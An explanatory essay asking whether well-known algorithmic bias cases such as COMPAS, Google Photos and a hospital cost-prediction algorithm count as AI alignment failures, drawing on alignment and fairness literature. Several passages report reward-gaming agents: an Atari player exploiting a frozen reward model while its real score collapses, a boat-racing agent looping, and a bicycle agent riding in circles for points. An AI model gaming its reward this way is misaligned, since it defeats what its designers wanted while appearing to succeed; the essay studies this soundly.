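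Their safeguards could nonetheless apply to discrimination. They warn that if a user forgets to assess some aspect of a task, the system may handle that aspect in an arbitrary and undesirable way, and they suggest training another agent to point out what the user has overlooked. Unequal treatment is easy to overlook, because a user who checks one result at a time won't see it. They also recommend testing the reward model and the agent on data held back from training. *Gender Shades* would have been a useful caution here, since a single score on that data may conceal a gap between groups.

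Leike and colleagues thank Iason Gabriel, among others, for detailed feedback. Gabriel argued in 2020 that following a person's expressed intentions may not be enough. Leike and colleagues deliberately left out the question of whose values should count, though people connected with the paper were familiar with it.

### Fairness as a "non-safety" issue

Critch and Krueger are the most explicit about what they exclude. They write in their preface that they "neglect many non-existential safety and social issues", and add that this is no judgement on the importance of those issues. They wanted to keep a long report focused on extinction, which they chose over other catastrophes because it is relatively concrete and almost everyone agrees that it would be bad. The bias cases are more concrete than any extinction scenario, but there is less agreement about them, and Northpointe and ProPublica disagreed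 about whether anything had gone wrong.

The report then divides the problems of present-day AI into safety issues and "non-safety issues". Self-driving cars illustrate safety issues because they can kill people, and methods that make them safer might also help with more powerful systems. The non-safety issues include fairness, accountability and transparency. Critch and Krueger explain that many such problems pose no immediate and direct risk to people's bodies or property, so people do not often regard them as AI safety problems.

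*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* defined an accident by its cause, whereas Critch and Krueger's distinction rests on the kind of harm. Neither the Google Photos label nor a lost job opportunity physically injures anyone. COMPAS is harder to classify, since a score that helps to keep someone in jail affects that person's body fairly directly. The word "many" allows for such exceptions, and their sentence reports how people usually classify these problems without quite endorsing it.

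Critch and Krueger also write that if AI becomes much more powerful, ethical problems in how people govern it could become matters of human survival, just as badly governed institutions can already endanger the public. On this view, fairness research is relevant to existential safety mainly for what it may contribute later. Present unfairness, as a harm in its own right, is among the issues that the preface sets aside.

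Two other choices make discrimination less central to the report. It excludes what Critch and Krueger call suboptimal futures, in which humanity survives without flourishing. A society that used AI to keep one group permanently at a disadvantage would seem to belong in that category. Where the report does discuss unequal groups, its concern is domination, a far larger inequality than a gap in error rates. In a passage on oversight of AI developers, Critch and Krueger consider how to make sure that no population gains overwhelming technological power over another, and suggest that a treaty might one day forbid it.

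In another respect, the report suits the cases better than the reward modelling paper that Krueger had worked on two years earlier. It treats aligning one system with one person as only the "first and simplest" step, and devotes much of its length to systems that must serve several people at once. It describes the meaning of alignment as much less clear when those people want different things. An employer and a job applicant are in that position, as are a court and a defendant.

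One of the 29 research directions is closely related to the dispute about COMPAS. Critch and Krueger want AI systems to report how confident they are and to be right about as often as they claim, so that about 90% of the statements made with 90% confidence are true. Developers could then ask for a trustworthy estimate of whether a powerful system was safe before they released it. This reliability is valuable, but it does not ensure that errors fall evenly across groups. COMPAS scores had a similar kind of reliability for the two groups in the dispute, yet one group still suffered far more of the false alarms.

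Critch and Krueger also say in the preface that most work relevant to human survival applies to smaller problems of safety and ethics, and that researchers tend to explain it through those smaller problems in order to be concrete. They welcome this because such overlaps could lead to "fruitful collaborations". The two documents from 2018 support only part of the claim about how researchers explain their work. Both use small, concrete examples, but most of these come from games and simulations.

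Leike and colleagues explain that games are useful because they have a true score. Researchers can hide it from the system, let the system learn from human feedback, and then compare what it learned with that score. In one experiment that they reproduce, a program playing Atari games earned more and more reward from a frozen reward model while its actual score collapsed. Such a clean comparison is rarely possible in the real world, as ProPublica's reliance on arrests had shown.

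Critch and Krueger separated safety from ethics, but a later survey by Ji and colleagues (2023) counts ethics among the objectives of alignment.

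## Have the cases been analysed as alignment failures?

In *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell spends about a page explaining the Google Photos error as an alignment failure, arguing that Google probably gave its software the wrong objective. Leike and colleagues, and Critch and Krueger, offer no similar analysis. Fairness researchers provided much of the material for analysing the other cases this way by showing that a system can predict the wrong quantity and that reasonable goals can conflict. Philosophers disagree about whether "misaligned" is the right word for such systems.

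### Google Photos and the price of a mistake

Russell's passage is about supervised learning, in which software learns a rule from examples that people have labelled, usually with the objective of making as few errors as possible. He sees no problem with this objective when the rule is used only for perception and passes probabilities to the rest of a system, such as 70% for a Norfolk terrier and 30% for a Norwich terrier, since even a safe superintelligent machine would need accurate perception. The objective becomes a problem when the rule also makes decisions, such as posting a label on someone's photograph, because those actions have consequences.

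Software that acts on uncertain information needs a loss function, which sets a penalty for each kind of mistake. Russell writes that it is "unclear how exactly this error occurred", but he considers it almost certain that Google's loss function was fixed and gave every mistake the same penalty. Mistaking a person for a gorilla would then have counted no more than mixing up two breeds of terrier. Neither Google nor its users wanted that, so on this account the objective was misspecified.

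A calculation with invented numbers shows how the penalties for mistakes can change the label. Suppose the software must choose between "gorilla" and "person". The expected penalty for a label is the probability that it is wrong multiplied by the penalty for that mistake. The penalty for calling a gorilla a person is always 1, while the penalty for calling a person a gorilla varies.

| Probability of "gorilla" | Cost of calling a person a gorilla | Expected cost of "gorilla" | Expected cost of "person" | Label chosen |
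|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 1 | 0.45 | 0.55 | gorilla |
| 55% | 100 | 45 | 0.55 | person |
| 99.9% | 100 | 0.1 | 0.999 | gorilla |

*All figures are illustrative.*

If both errors count as equally bad, the software picks the more probable label. Counting the insult as 100 times worse changes the label in the second row, because the software then uses the gorilla label only when its probability is above 99%.

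Russell proposes that the software should treat the severity of each labelling error as uncertain. He does not think Google could simply have written down better values, because an app with thousands of labels has millions of possible confusions, each with its own severity. The software could occasionally ask its designer whether it is worse to mistake a dog for a cat or a person for an animal, and it could leave some pictures unlabelled.

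The reason for asking is the same as in the "off-switch game", a simple model from Russell's group that Quanta Magazine describes. A robot is considering an expensive hotel booking for its owner, and the booking is worth somewhere between −40 and +60 to her, with an average of +10. If the robot books without asking, her expected gain is 10. If it asks first, she can reject a bad booking, so her expected gain rises, to 18 if every value in the range is equally likely.

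None of this helps in the last row of the table, where at 99.9% the software still chooses "gorilla", even if leaving the picture blank costs only 0.3. The cost of the insult would have to exceed 999 to change the result. Costs help only when the software's probabilities reflect its real chance of being wrong. If Google's training pictures included few dark-skinned people, the model could have been confidently wrong about them. The fault would then lie in its perception, and Russell considers the objective for perception unproblematic. The public evidence can't settle whether this happened, because it doesn't include the software's probabilities.

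Researchers often disagree about where a bias comes from. *Fuck the Algorithm* (2025), a philosophy paper, calls the role of algorithms themselves "a matter of some controversy" and separates the location of a bias from the responsibility for it. It also describes the debate among researchers as acrimonious and refers to press coverage of a 2020 quarrel during which Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, quit Twitter. The distinction is useful for Google Photos because Google chose both the error costs and the training pictures, and so was responsible for the bias whichever of them it was in.

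Russell uses the Google Photos case to illustrate his argument that people cannot keep correcting objectives by trial and error as machines become more intelligent. He also gives other examples, including a simulation that was supposed to evolve fast-moving creatures but produced very tall ones that fell over. Unlike the simulation, the Google Photos case had a victim, but his argument would hold without that case.

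### Predicting arrests and predicting costs

COMPAS scores are tested against re-arrest, a proxy for re-offending. If police are more likely to catch offenders in one group than in another, the proxy makes the first group look more dangerous than it is. Changing how different errors are weighted would not fix this.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two groups have 1,000 people each and that 400 people in each group commit a new crime. Police arrest half of the offenders in one group (200 people) and three quarters in the other (300 people). A perfect forecast of arrests would rate the second group 50% riskier, although both groups reoffended at the same rate. Checking the forecast against arrest records would not reveal the problem, and more data would only make the estimate of the gap more precise.

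*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) found a proxy problem of this kind in American health care. Health systems used a commercial algorithm to select patients with complex needs for extra help. The algorithm predicted the cost of each patient's care, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. But unequal access to care meant that less money was spent on Black patients than on white patients, so Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

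The algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied is a clearer example of a wrong proxy than COMPAS. They could compare its scores with medical signs of illness, whereas there is no full record of crimes to compare with the COMPAS scores. ProPublica's data therefore can't be used to work out how much of the difference in re-arrest rates between Black and white defendants came from policing. Changing the proxy doesn't fully solve the problem, because medical records also depend on who gets to see a doctor.

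Both cases closely fit alignment researchers' idea of a misspecified objective. A hospital that optimises predicted cost repeats the mistake that Leike and colleagues saw in machine translation, with more at stake. Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, cite both ProPublica's investigation and the Obermeyer study, but they do not mention the main fault, which was the choice of what to predict. They attribute racial bias in criminal justice to "historically compromised data". They cite the Obermeyer study as an example of "healthcare diagnostics" that perform poorly for some groups, although the algorithm ranked patients for extra care and did not diagnose them.

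Gabriel and Ghazavi also discuss proxies in a later section on technical problems, where they warn that evaluating a machine by simple proxies makes faulty behaviour more likely. Their example, a cleaning robot whose designers check only for visible dirt, closely follows the one in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The hospital algorithm would have illustrated the same point with a real case involving patients.

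### When fairness goals conflict

Northpointe and ProPublica measured fairness in different ways, and no better version of COMPAS could have satisfied both. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova explained why in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017), using an equation that links four quantities. For any one group of defendants:

- p is the base rate, the share of the group with a new arrest
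- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people with a higher-risk score who have a new arrest
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of people with a new arrest who had a low score
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people with no new arrest who had a higher-risk score

The equation is:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The false positive rate follows from the definitions. In a group of N people, pN have a new arrest, and the score correctly flags p(1 − FNR)N of them. A share PPV of all flags are correct and the remaining 1 − PPV are false alarms, so the number of false alarms is the number of correct flags times (1 − PPV)/PPV. The false positive rate is the number of false alarms divided by (1 − p)N, the number of people with no new arrest.

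Suppose a score has a PPV of 60% and an FNR of 35% for each of two groups of 3,000 people, which differ only in their base rates.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with a new arrest (base rate) | 1,500 (50%) | 1,200 (40%) |
| Correctly flagged | 975 | 780 |
| Wrongly flagged | 650 | 520 |
| People with no new arrest | 1,500 | 1,800 |
| False positive rate | 43.3% | 28.9% |

*All figures are illustrative.*

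An innocent person in group A is about one and a half times as likely to be flagged as an innocent person in group B. With ProPublica's rounded numbers, the equation also gives unequal false positive rates, about 44% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants. These are close to the 44.9% and 23.5% that ProPublica counted.

A designer can equalise the false positive rates only by making the false negative rates (FNR) or the PPVs unequal. To bring group A's false positive rate down to 28.9% while keeping the PPV at 60%, the score would have to miss 57% of the people in group A who have a new arrest, compared with 35% in group B. Keeping the FNR at 35% would raise group A's PPV to 69%, so the same score would mean a higher risk for a person in group A than for one in group B. The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal or if the score produces no false positives.

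Russell's remedy for misalignment assumes there is a true loss function to discover. That is reasonable for Google Photos, since hardly anyone would disagree that calling a person a gorilla is worse than an ordinary labelling error. It is harder to see whose loss function would be the true one for COMPAS. A defendant who will not re-offend cares most about the false positive rate, a judge needs a score that means the same thing for everyone, and someone worried about becoming the next victim cares about the false negative rate. A machine that asked these people about their preferences would get a different answer from each.

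Chouldechova's result leaves open whether there is a correct objective. A designer could combine the three measures in a single objective, and some ways of weighing them may be easier to defend than others. But the weights have to come from a moral or political argument, because neither the equation nor the data supplies them. Quanta Magazine raises a related problem for Russell's approach, that one person can hold conflicting values, and reports his suggestion that robots learn how people want their own preferences to change. That may help a robot whose one owner has conflicting values, but it would not settle a dispute between a court and a defendant.

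The result also takes the base rates as given. In the invented example about policing, the two groups committed crimes at the same rate but were arrested at different rates. A score with equal PPVs and equal FNRs would have to produce unequal false positive rates when measured against arrests, but could satisfy all three conditions when measured against actual crimes. Part of the conflict in Broward County could therefore come from the proxy, though we can't determine how much from ProPublica's data.

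At least one large safety document draws on this research. The reference list of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, includes Chouldechova's paper, another on "inherent trade-offs" in fairness, and one by Ben Green on escaping the impossibility result by moving "from formal to substantive" fairness.

### Misaligned with whom?

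Gabriel and Ghazavi apply the word "alignment" directly to biased systems. They argue that no large-scale technology is neutral about values. One of their older examples is the low bridges Robert Moses built in New York, which limited public transport from poorer and mostly non-white neighbourhoods to wealthier public spaces. They see algorithmic bias as the same problem in machine learning. After citing ProPublica, *Gender Shades* and Obermeyer, they conclude that such systems are not aligned with fairness "or with what we as a society want them to do", and they call this "social value misalignment".

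Gabriel and Ghazavi define alignment more broadly than Leike and colleagues, who considered one agent and one user. They object that instructions, intentions and preferences can all be misinformed, irrational or unethical, so a system that follows them perfectly can still do harm. They argue that AI systems should follow principles widely endorsed by the people the systems affect.

Gabriel and Ghazavi cite the cases as evidence that today's systems are already misaligned with society, but give each only a clause. The cases appear where the chapter explains what AI has in common with earlier technology. Its discussion of technical alignment relies mostly on other material, such as the boat-racing program that Everitt and colleagues had used. The chapter treats both bias and technical alignment as part of value alignment, but a reader could still take bias for the social part of the problem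 and misspecified objectives for the technical part.

The phrase "what we as a society want" is also difficult to apply to COMPAS, because people disagreed about what they wanted. Gabriel and Ghazavi accept that reasonable people hold different moral views and doubt that surveys can resolve these differences. They cite the Moral Machine experiment, which asked millions of people how a self-driving car should choose between victims. Respondents in poorer countries tended to give more weight to the lives of people with high social status, a preference that Gabriel and Ghazavi consider hard to justify.

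Osoba, Boudreaux and Yeung (2020), in *Steps Towards Value-Aligned Systems*, also treat violations of fairness norms as value misalignment. They say research focuses too much on individual pieces of software, and they want assessments of the whole system of people and machines around them. For COMPAS, that system would include the police whose arrests provide the data and the judges who read the scores.

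The philosopher Leonard Dung (2023), in *Current cases of AI misalignment and their implications for future risks*, defines the alignment problem more narrowly, as building AI systems that try to do what their designers want. He treats whose values a system ought to follow as a separate question, which he calls the "ethical alignment problem". He judges alignment by whether the designers are happy with the system's goals.

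The bias cases give different results under this test. Google apologised for its label and Amazon gave up on its hiring tool, so neither company was happy with the result. Northpointe, however, defended COMPAS, so by Dung's definition the tool may have been well aligned with its designers, and the complaint against it would fall under ethical alignment. Gabriel and Ghazavi would call COMPAS misaligned because they ask what society wants.

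Dung also distinguishes misalignment from incompetence. A simple chess program that loses to mediocre opponents is still trying to win, so it is weak but not misaligned. One way to apply this distinction to the bias cases is to ask whether a more accurate system would do the same harm. A better image classifier would make the gorilla mistake less often, however its training weighted different errors, so part of that failure may have been incompetence. A better predictor of arrests or medical spending would reproduce the unfairness more accurately, so in those cases the goal itself is at fault.

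Dung's own cases are large language models and game-playing agents. He counts discriminatory output, such as racist or sexist text, among the faults of ChatGPT as of January 2023. He attributes this to developers first training such systems to predict human writing, much of which is objectionable. Amazon's engineers had a similar problem with their archive of résumés.

Dung concludes from his cases that misalignment is hard to detect, predict and remedy. COMPAS would have supported the claim about detection, and Amazon's tool the claim about remedies. But Dung also writes that misalignment tends to make a system less useful, which would give companies a reason to fix it. The COMPAS and health-care cases fit this claim less well, because the people who lose out are not the customers. A score with unequal false positive rates can still be useful to a court, and an accurate forecast of costs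 can be useful to whoever pays the bills.

### Does a classifier have goals?

One objection to calling these systems misaligned is that alignment concerns goals, and a classifier doesn't pursue any. COMPAS turns a questionnaire and a criminal record into a score from 1 to 10. It makes no plans and doesn't react if a judge ignores the score. On this view, calling COMPAS misaligned makes no more sense than calling a faulty thermometer misaligned, and "inaccurate" or "unjust" would be better words.

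Dung's answer relies on a modest idea of what a goal is, taken from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A system has a goal if attributing that goal to it helps people predict, understand or control its behaviour. Dung adds that such attributions describe real patterns in the behaviour and aren't just a way of talking. He admits that goals may be harder to specify in supervised learning, but thinks they depend on the task developers train the system to do.

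Amazon's tool shows why analysing a case as an alignment failure can be worthwhile. Describing the tool's goal as finding applicants who resemble past ones explains why it marked down the word "women's". It also suggests that deleting the word would not be enough, because other differences between men's and women's résumés would remain, which is what worried the engineers. A list of the tool's individual errors would have given them less warning.

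COMPAS fits the idea less well. Dung writes that a system typically has a goal when it aims for certain states in many kinds of situation and tries to keep them when something interferes. COMPAS does neither. Gabriel and Ghazavi also use Dennett's idea, but they apply it to systems that can learn and surprise their designers, which they contrast with simple artefacts such as hammers. A risk score is somewhere between such systems and a hammer.

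Another reply doesn't assume that the machine has goals. Russell describes "reflex agents", programs that connect what they perceive directly to an action. He compares them to the human blink, which protects the eye although the blinking circuit contains no representation of the eye or of anything that might damage it. A reflex agent likewise carries out its designer's objective without representing it. Russell's account of Google Photos, which follows shortly afterwards, works the same way. The mismatch is between the loss function Google chose and the one it would have wanted, and neither depends on any goal of the classifier's.

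Dung mentions the alignment literature's distinction between outer alignment, which is choosing a correct goal, and inner alignment, which is making sure that the system pursues it. The problems with costs, proxies and conflicting measures are all outer alignment problems. They arise when people decide what to ask for, so they can occur in software that has no goals. The cases therefore provide little evidence about inner alignment, or about whether a capable machine might pursue aims of its own and resist correction.

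This reply also attributes the failure to the people who built the system, as many fairness researchers would. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) argues that work on value alignment has focused too narrowly on technical components and the mathematics of the objective or reward function. It also endorses an argument by Timnit Gebru, co-author of *Gender Shades*, and Émile Torres that talk of "misaligned" AI as a threat to human survival helps developers avoid accountability. Technical accounts of the bias cases could have a similar effect. If Google's error is described as a problem with a loss function, it is easy to forget that Google decided to release the app. But the technical account can also make responsibility clearer, since someone at Google chose the loss function, just as someone chose to predict medical costs.

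### Does bias belong to AI safety?

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that bias is part of AI safety. They defend a "Safety Conception", under which a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. This definition covers both studies of biased face software and studies of machines that might seize power. Bias could still be part of AI safety without being a form of misalignment.

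Harding and Kirk-Giannini acknowledge that many researchers in the field would accept the broad definition of AI safety if asked, and they quote the description of accidents in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* as an example. They object that researchers often behave as if a narrower definition were true. Some hold what they call the Catastrophic Conception, which treats AI safety as the study of catastrophic risks from future systems. Others hold the Engineering Conception, which treats it as a branch of safety engineering, the discipline that identifies and manages hazards in engineered systems. *Concrete Problems* itself shows this gap between definition and practice, since it leaves fairness to other researchers.

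Harding and Kirk-Giannini ask which conception of AI safety is best. They judge each candidate by whether it explains why the field's typical projects belong together and whether it helps to reduce harm. On the first criterion, they point out that most technical safety research uses existing systems and that much of it has no special connection to catastrophe. They add that harms of different sizes can have the same source. For example, a language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of its training text.

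In their argument about reducing harm, they compare three imaginary research communities. The first chooses which projects to fund and which experts to consult based only on how much harm they are likely to prevent. The second considers only future catastrophes, and the third considers only engineering methods. They argue that the second and third would do worse, because each would automatically reject some useful work. They respond to the worry that catastrophes would get less attention in the first community by saying that research on catastrophes would still get priority if it was the best way to reduce harm, though they suspect it would not always be.

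The comparison somewhat favours Harding and Kirk-Giannini's own view, because it assumes that a broad community would judge merit well. Researchers have limited time and know some subjects better than others. A field can reasonably narrow its subject, as Critch and Krueger did, if another field is handling the rest. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's stronger argument is that the boundaries of a discipline affect which researchers governments consult, so leaving bias out of AI safety can also leave experts on bias out of policy discussions.

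Some fairness research falls outside even Harding and Kirk-Giannini's broad definition of safety research. They note that safety research mostly assumes that an outcome is harmful and can be measured, and that work questioning these assumptions often belongs elsewhere. They give the debate over whether fairness in AI can be measured as an example. COMPAS therefore fits their definition awkwardly. A project to reduce false positives among Black defendants would count as safety research, but an inquiry into whether false positive rates are the right measure of fairness might not, even though the project would depend on its answer.

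They recommend that research on social harms and on catastrophic harms appear in the same venues, that AI laboratories not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and that funders of AI safety support work that is not presented as reducing catastrophic risk. They make little use of the bias cases. They cite *Gender Shades* in a footnote as one of three references for algorithmic bias, and their reference list has no entry for Julia Angwin, the lead reporter on *Machine Bias*, or for Chouldechova.

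## How did popular books on alignment and AI risk use the cases?

Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem* (2020) devotes its whole first part to biased data, unfair risk scores and opaque models, far more space than any of the research agendas gave them. Christian, a non-fiction writer who studied computer science and philosophy, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that he began full-time work on the book in 2016 (Wiblin and Harris 2021, *Brian Christian on the alignment problem*). ProPublica published *Machine Bias* at about that time, and Amodei and colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had recently warned of long-term danger, and Cathy O'Neil's *Weapons of Math Destruction* had warned about algorithms already in use.

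Christian suspected that technical AI safety and research on fairness, accountability and transparency "were really part of the same project". He argued that people want machine learning to do what they mean, whether the system is a parole formula with six parameters or a language model with 100 billion. About half of the people he spoke to agreed. Dario Amodei, who was among them, told him early on that the two kinds of problem were closely related even at a technical level. By contrast, Amodei's own paper had given fairness only one question in a review of related work.

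The "about half" figure is a writer's recollection of his conversations, so it shows only that the people he happened to ask disagreed about whether safety and fairness are one project. The book is a better test. If safety and fairness are one project, the bias cases should matter to its later chapters, which are about systems that act.

### Word2vec, COMPAS and a burning boat

The prologue contains no bias case. It tells the story of Walter Pitts, a runaway teenager and self-taught logician who worked with the neurologist Warren McCulloch on the first mathematical model of a network of neurons. The cases come in the introduction, which Christian starts with word2vec, according to SuperSummary's study guide *The Alignment Problem*. Word2vec, a program Google released in 2013, turns each word into a list of numbers by learning to predict which words appear near each other. People can do arithmetic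 with these lists to find relationships between words, such as that Beijing relates to China much as Moscow relates to Russia.

In 2015 the Microsoft researchers Tolga Bolukbasi and Adam Kalai asked the program for "doctor − man + woman" and got "nurse". A toy version with two invented numbers per word shows how this happens. The first number measures how much more often a word appears near male words than female ones, and the second measures how medical the word is. If "man" is (1, 0), "woman" is (−1, 0) and "doctor" is (0.5, 3), the result is (−1.5, 3). A word that is just as medical and usually appears near female words, such as "nurse", will be close to that point. The program learned the stereotype from the text, without anyone writing it in.

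Christian then turns to COMPAS and ProPublica's investigation, and after that to Amodei in the autumn of 2016, staring at a burning boat in a video game. Everitt and colleagues used the same racing program as their main example of a misspecified objective. *The Alignment Problem* presents it as a system stuck in a destructive loop because of how its designers rewarded it.

Christian defines the alignment problem on pages 12 and 13, after all three examples. He compares people who use machine learning to the sorcerer's apprentice, who gives a tireless force imprecise instructions and cannot stop it. He writes that the problem is how to ensure that models "capture our norms and values, understand what we mean or intend" and do what we want. On page 15 he attributes the recent alarm about AI to research approaching general intelligence and to existing systems affecting more and more of people's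 lives.

The introduction presents a risk score and a game-playing agent as examples of the same thing before using the term "alignment". This order implies that the term covers both. Gabriel and Ghazavi, writing at about the same time, kept the two kinds of example further apart.

The analogy with the sorcerer's apprentice fits some of the examples better than others. It fits the boat, whose designers gave it an imprecise instruction, and it fits COMPAS if the problem is that re-arrest stands in for re-offending. It doesn't fit word2vec very well, because the program summarised how people use words, as its designers asked.

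### Representation

The first chapter, "Representation", is about training data. Christian begins with Frank Rosenblatt, who in 1958 demonstrated the perceptron, an early neural network that adjusted itself after each mistake. He then moves to AlexNet, which Alex Krizhevsky built with Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton and which transformed image recognition in 2012. Jacky Alciné's complaint about Google Photos comes next, so readers see it as a consequence of AlexNet's success.

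Christian attributes the Google Photos error mainly to who is in the data. On page 29 he quotes the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who says that less data leads to worse predictions and that there is by definition proportionately less data about minorities. Christian compares training data to Kodak's "Shirley card", a picture of a white woman. Laboratories used the card for decades to calibrate colour film, so the film reproduced darker skin badly. He also quotes the communications scholar Lorna Roth, who was surprised by how few researchers had looked for skin-tone bias in the equipment itself.

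Hardt's claim that there is "by definition" less data about minorities holds only when data is collected in proportion to the population. Developers can collect more pictures of a small group than its share of the population would give, as Buolamwini and Gebru did when they chose portraits of members of African and European parliaments for their test.

Christian next turns to Joy Buolamwini. According to SuperSummary, he tells how she found as an undergraduate that face software failed to detect her own face, and how she later measured the racial and gender imbalance in commonly used datasets. She sent her results to several companies and got a positive response only from IBM, whose software had the largest error rate in *Gender Shades*. Christian presents the audit through Buolamwini's life, so a general reader sees why she thought of running it. ProPublica and Reuters had also told their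 cases as human stories, which the alignment agendas never did.

On pages 33 and 34 Christian asks what to do if a dataset is as inclusive as possible "and it's the world itself that's biased". He returns to word2vec, where collecting more text wouldn't help because the program would learn the same stereotypes more precisely. Researchers have instead tried "debiasing", which means finding the numbers that carry a stereotype and adjusting them without damaging the useful ones. In the toy example, they would move "doctor" from 0.5 to 0 on the gendered number. The method requires somebody to decide which associations are stereotypes and which are facts about the world.

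The publisher's description of Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem* opens with systems that sort CVs for years before anyone discovers their gender bias. That sounds like Amazon's recruiting tool, though the description names no company. Christian also discusses how CV-screening software might favour male applicants if it uses word lists that link men with certain jobs.

Toward the end of the chapter, Christian writes that modelling the world as it is "is one thing", but that people who use a model begin to change the world with it (p. 49). On the same page he quotes the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who warns that companies might still be using today's models in 50 years.

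### Fairness

Christian gives COMPAS the longest treatment of the four cases, in the second chapter, and begins with several pages on the history of risk scores. In 1927 Hinton Clabaugh, the head of the Illinois parole board, commissioned a study of the state's parole system, which the public thought too lenient. The sociologist Ernest Burgess collected data on parolees and proposed a one-page summary for each prisoner, with factors that predicted success or failure. Only two states used such tools in 1970, but half did by 2000. Tim Brennan, a statistician who had worked on market research at Unilever, founded Northpointe with Dave Wells, hoping to make decisions about prisoners more consistent.

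This history makes the chapter fairer to Northpointe than a summary of *Machine Bias* alone would be. People introduced the scores because they distrusted parole boards' judgement, and a critic of COMPAS has to say what should replace it. Christian writes on page 51 that the idea of making society fairer by replacing human judgement with numbers is "nearly a century old" even in criminal justice.

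Julia Angwin, the lead reporter on *Machine Bias*, is the central figure of the next part. Christian follows the argument to the end of July 2016, when ProPublica replied and accepted Northpointe's claims. On page 61 he reports that COMPAS was calibrated, meaning a given score corresponded to the same risk for Black and white defendants, and that it was right about 61% of the time for both groups. He then turns to the other 39%, where the mistakes affected the two groups very differently.

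The 61% figure is roughly the share of *higher-risk* scores that proved correct. In ProPublica's data, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants with higher-risk scores were arrested again. The other 39% consists only of false alarms, so it excludes white defendants who received low scores and were later re-arrested. If low scores also count as predictions, ProPublica's figures imply that COMPAS was right about approximately 64% of Black defendants and 67% of white defendants. Christian also repeats ProPublica's phrase that each group was "twice as likely" to suffer its own kind of mistake, but the ratios are 1.9 for false alarms and 1.7 for missed re-arrests. None of this affects his main point, that two reasonable ways of measuring fairness led to opposite conclusions.

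Christian then follows the researchers who took up the question. Cynthia Dwork, with Hardt and others, had been working on mathematical definitions of fairness for several years before *Machine Bias*. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan were comparing algorithms with judges in decisions about pretrial detention, and Alexandra Chouldechova was building a visual dashboard for examining risk scores. Kleinberg's group and Chouldechova separately reached the impossibility result, which shows that no score can meet both sides' definitions of fairness when the groups' re-arrest rates differ.

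On pages 64 and 65, Christian also explains "redundant encodings", which are other columns in a dataset that carry the same information as race. Deleting the race column therefore removes little of that information, and it also makes it impossible to check for bias. One engineer told Christian that his managers insisted on unbiased models, but the company's privacy policy barred the engineers from seeing anyone's race or gender, so they had no idea whether the models were biased. Bostrom and Yudkowsky had described the same difficulty in a hypothetical mortgage algorithm that used addresses as a proxy for race.

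On page 76 Christian writes that people who evade arrest enter the data as low-risk, while wrongly convicted people and those in heavily policed areas enter it as high-risk. He says this should worry "conservatives and progressives alike", since a dangerous offender who is never caught makes similar offenders look safe. He is especially concerned about predictive policing, where software uses arrest records to direct officers, who then produce more arrest records.

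An invented example shows how such a loop hides the software's error. Suppose two neighbourhoods have 200 crimes a year each, police send 60 officers to one and 40 to the other, and each officer makes one arrest a year. The records then show 60 arrests and 40. If the software assigns next year's officers in proportion to arrests, it will send 60 and 40 again, and the new arrests will seem to confirm its forecast. The gap will never close, even though both neighbourhoods have the same amount of crime. If the software gave the neighbourhood with more arrests more than a proportional share of officers, the gap would grow.

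In this passage, Christian uses COMPAS as evidence that a prediction can be accurate by its own measure and still be wrong about what people wanted to know. He needs a real system with real arrest records to make this argument. The alignment agendas made a similar point with games, whereas the wrong measure in Christian's example can keep someone in jail.

### Transparency

The third chapter starts with a project to predict which pneumonia patients would survive, so that hospitals could decide whom to admit. In the 1990s Rich Caruana, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon, helped to train several models on records of about 15,000 patients. His neural network was the most accurate, but a simpler model, whose rules people could read, had learned that asthma lowered a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. The pattern was real, because doctors sent asthmatics straight to intensive care, and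 the extra care made them less likely to die than other patients.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of asthmatic patients die with intensive care, 20% would die without it, and 10% of other patients die. A model trained on the records would rank asthmatics as the safer group and recommend treating them at home. Among 1,000 asthmatics, deaths would then rise from 50 to 200. The forecast is correct only as long as doctors treat asthma as an emergency, which they would stop doing if they followed the recommendation. Caruana could see the rule in the simple model and feared that the neural network had learned the same rule, or something worse, where nobody could find it. His team decided against using the neural network.

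The asthma rule links the risk scores to the alignment problem more closely than the Google Photos error does. The problem arose in going from a prediction to a decision, not from faulty labels or any prejudice against asthmatics at the hospital. Russell located the problem with Google's labels at the same step.

The chapter later returns to COMPAS. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, showed in 2018 that a simple model anyone could read predicted re-offending about as well as COMPAS. This weakens one defence of secret scores, that accuracy requires complexity. A readable model also trained on arrest records would share their faults, but a defendant could at least see how it reached its score. The rest of the chapter covers ways to look inside complicated networks, research that both fairness and safety researchers need.

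### From risk scores to rewards

The second part, "Agency", is about reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives rewards and learns to get more of them. Christian traces the idea from the psychologist Edward Thorndike, who studied how animals repeat what satisfies them, to the discovery that dopamine in the brain works much like a learning algorithm. Researchers usually take the rewards as given and ask which behaviour earns the most. Christian is more interested in how to choose rewards that will produce the behaviour people want, which he calls the alignment problem "in the context of a reinforcement learner" (p. 151, quoted in a reader's notes on Hardcover's page for *The Alignment Problem*).

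His favourite example is a virtual bicycle. In the 1990s Danish researchers wanted a program to ride to a destination and gave it extra points for getting closer. The program ended up riding in circles as fast as it could, because it earned points during the half of each circle that took it closer and lost none during the other half.

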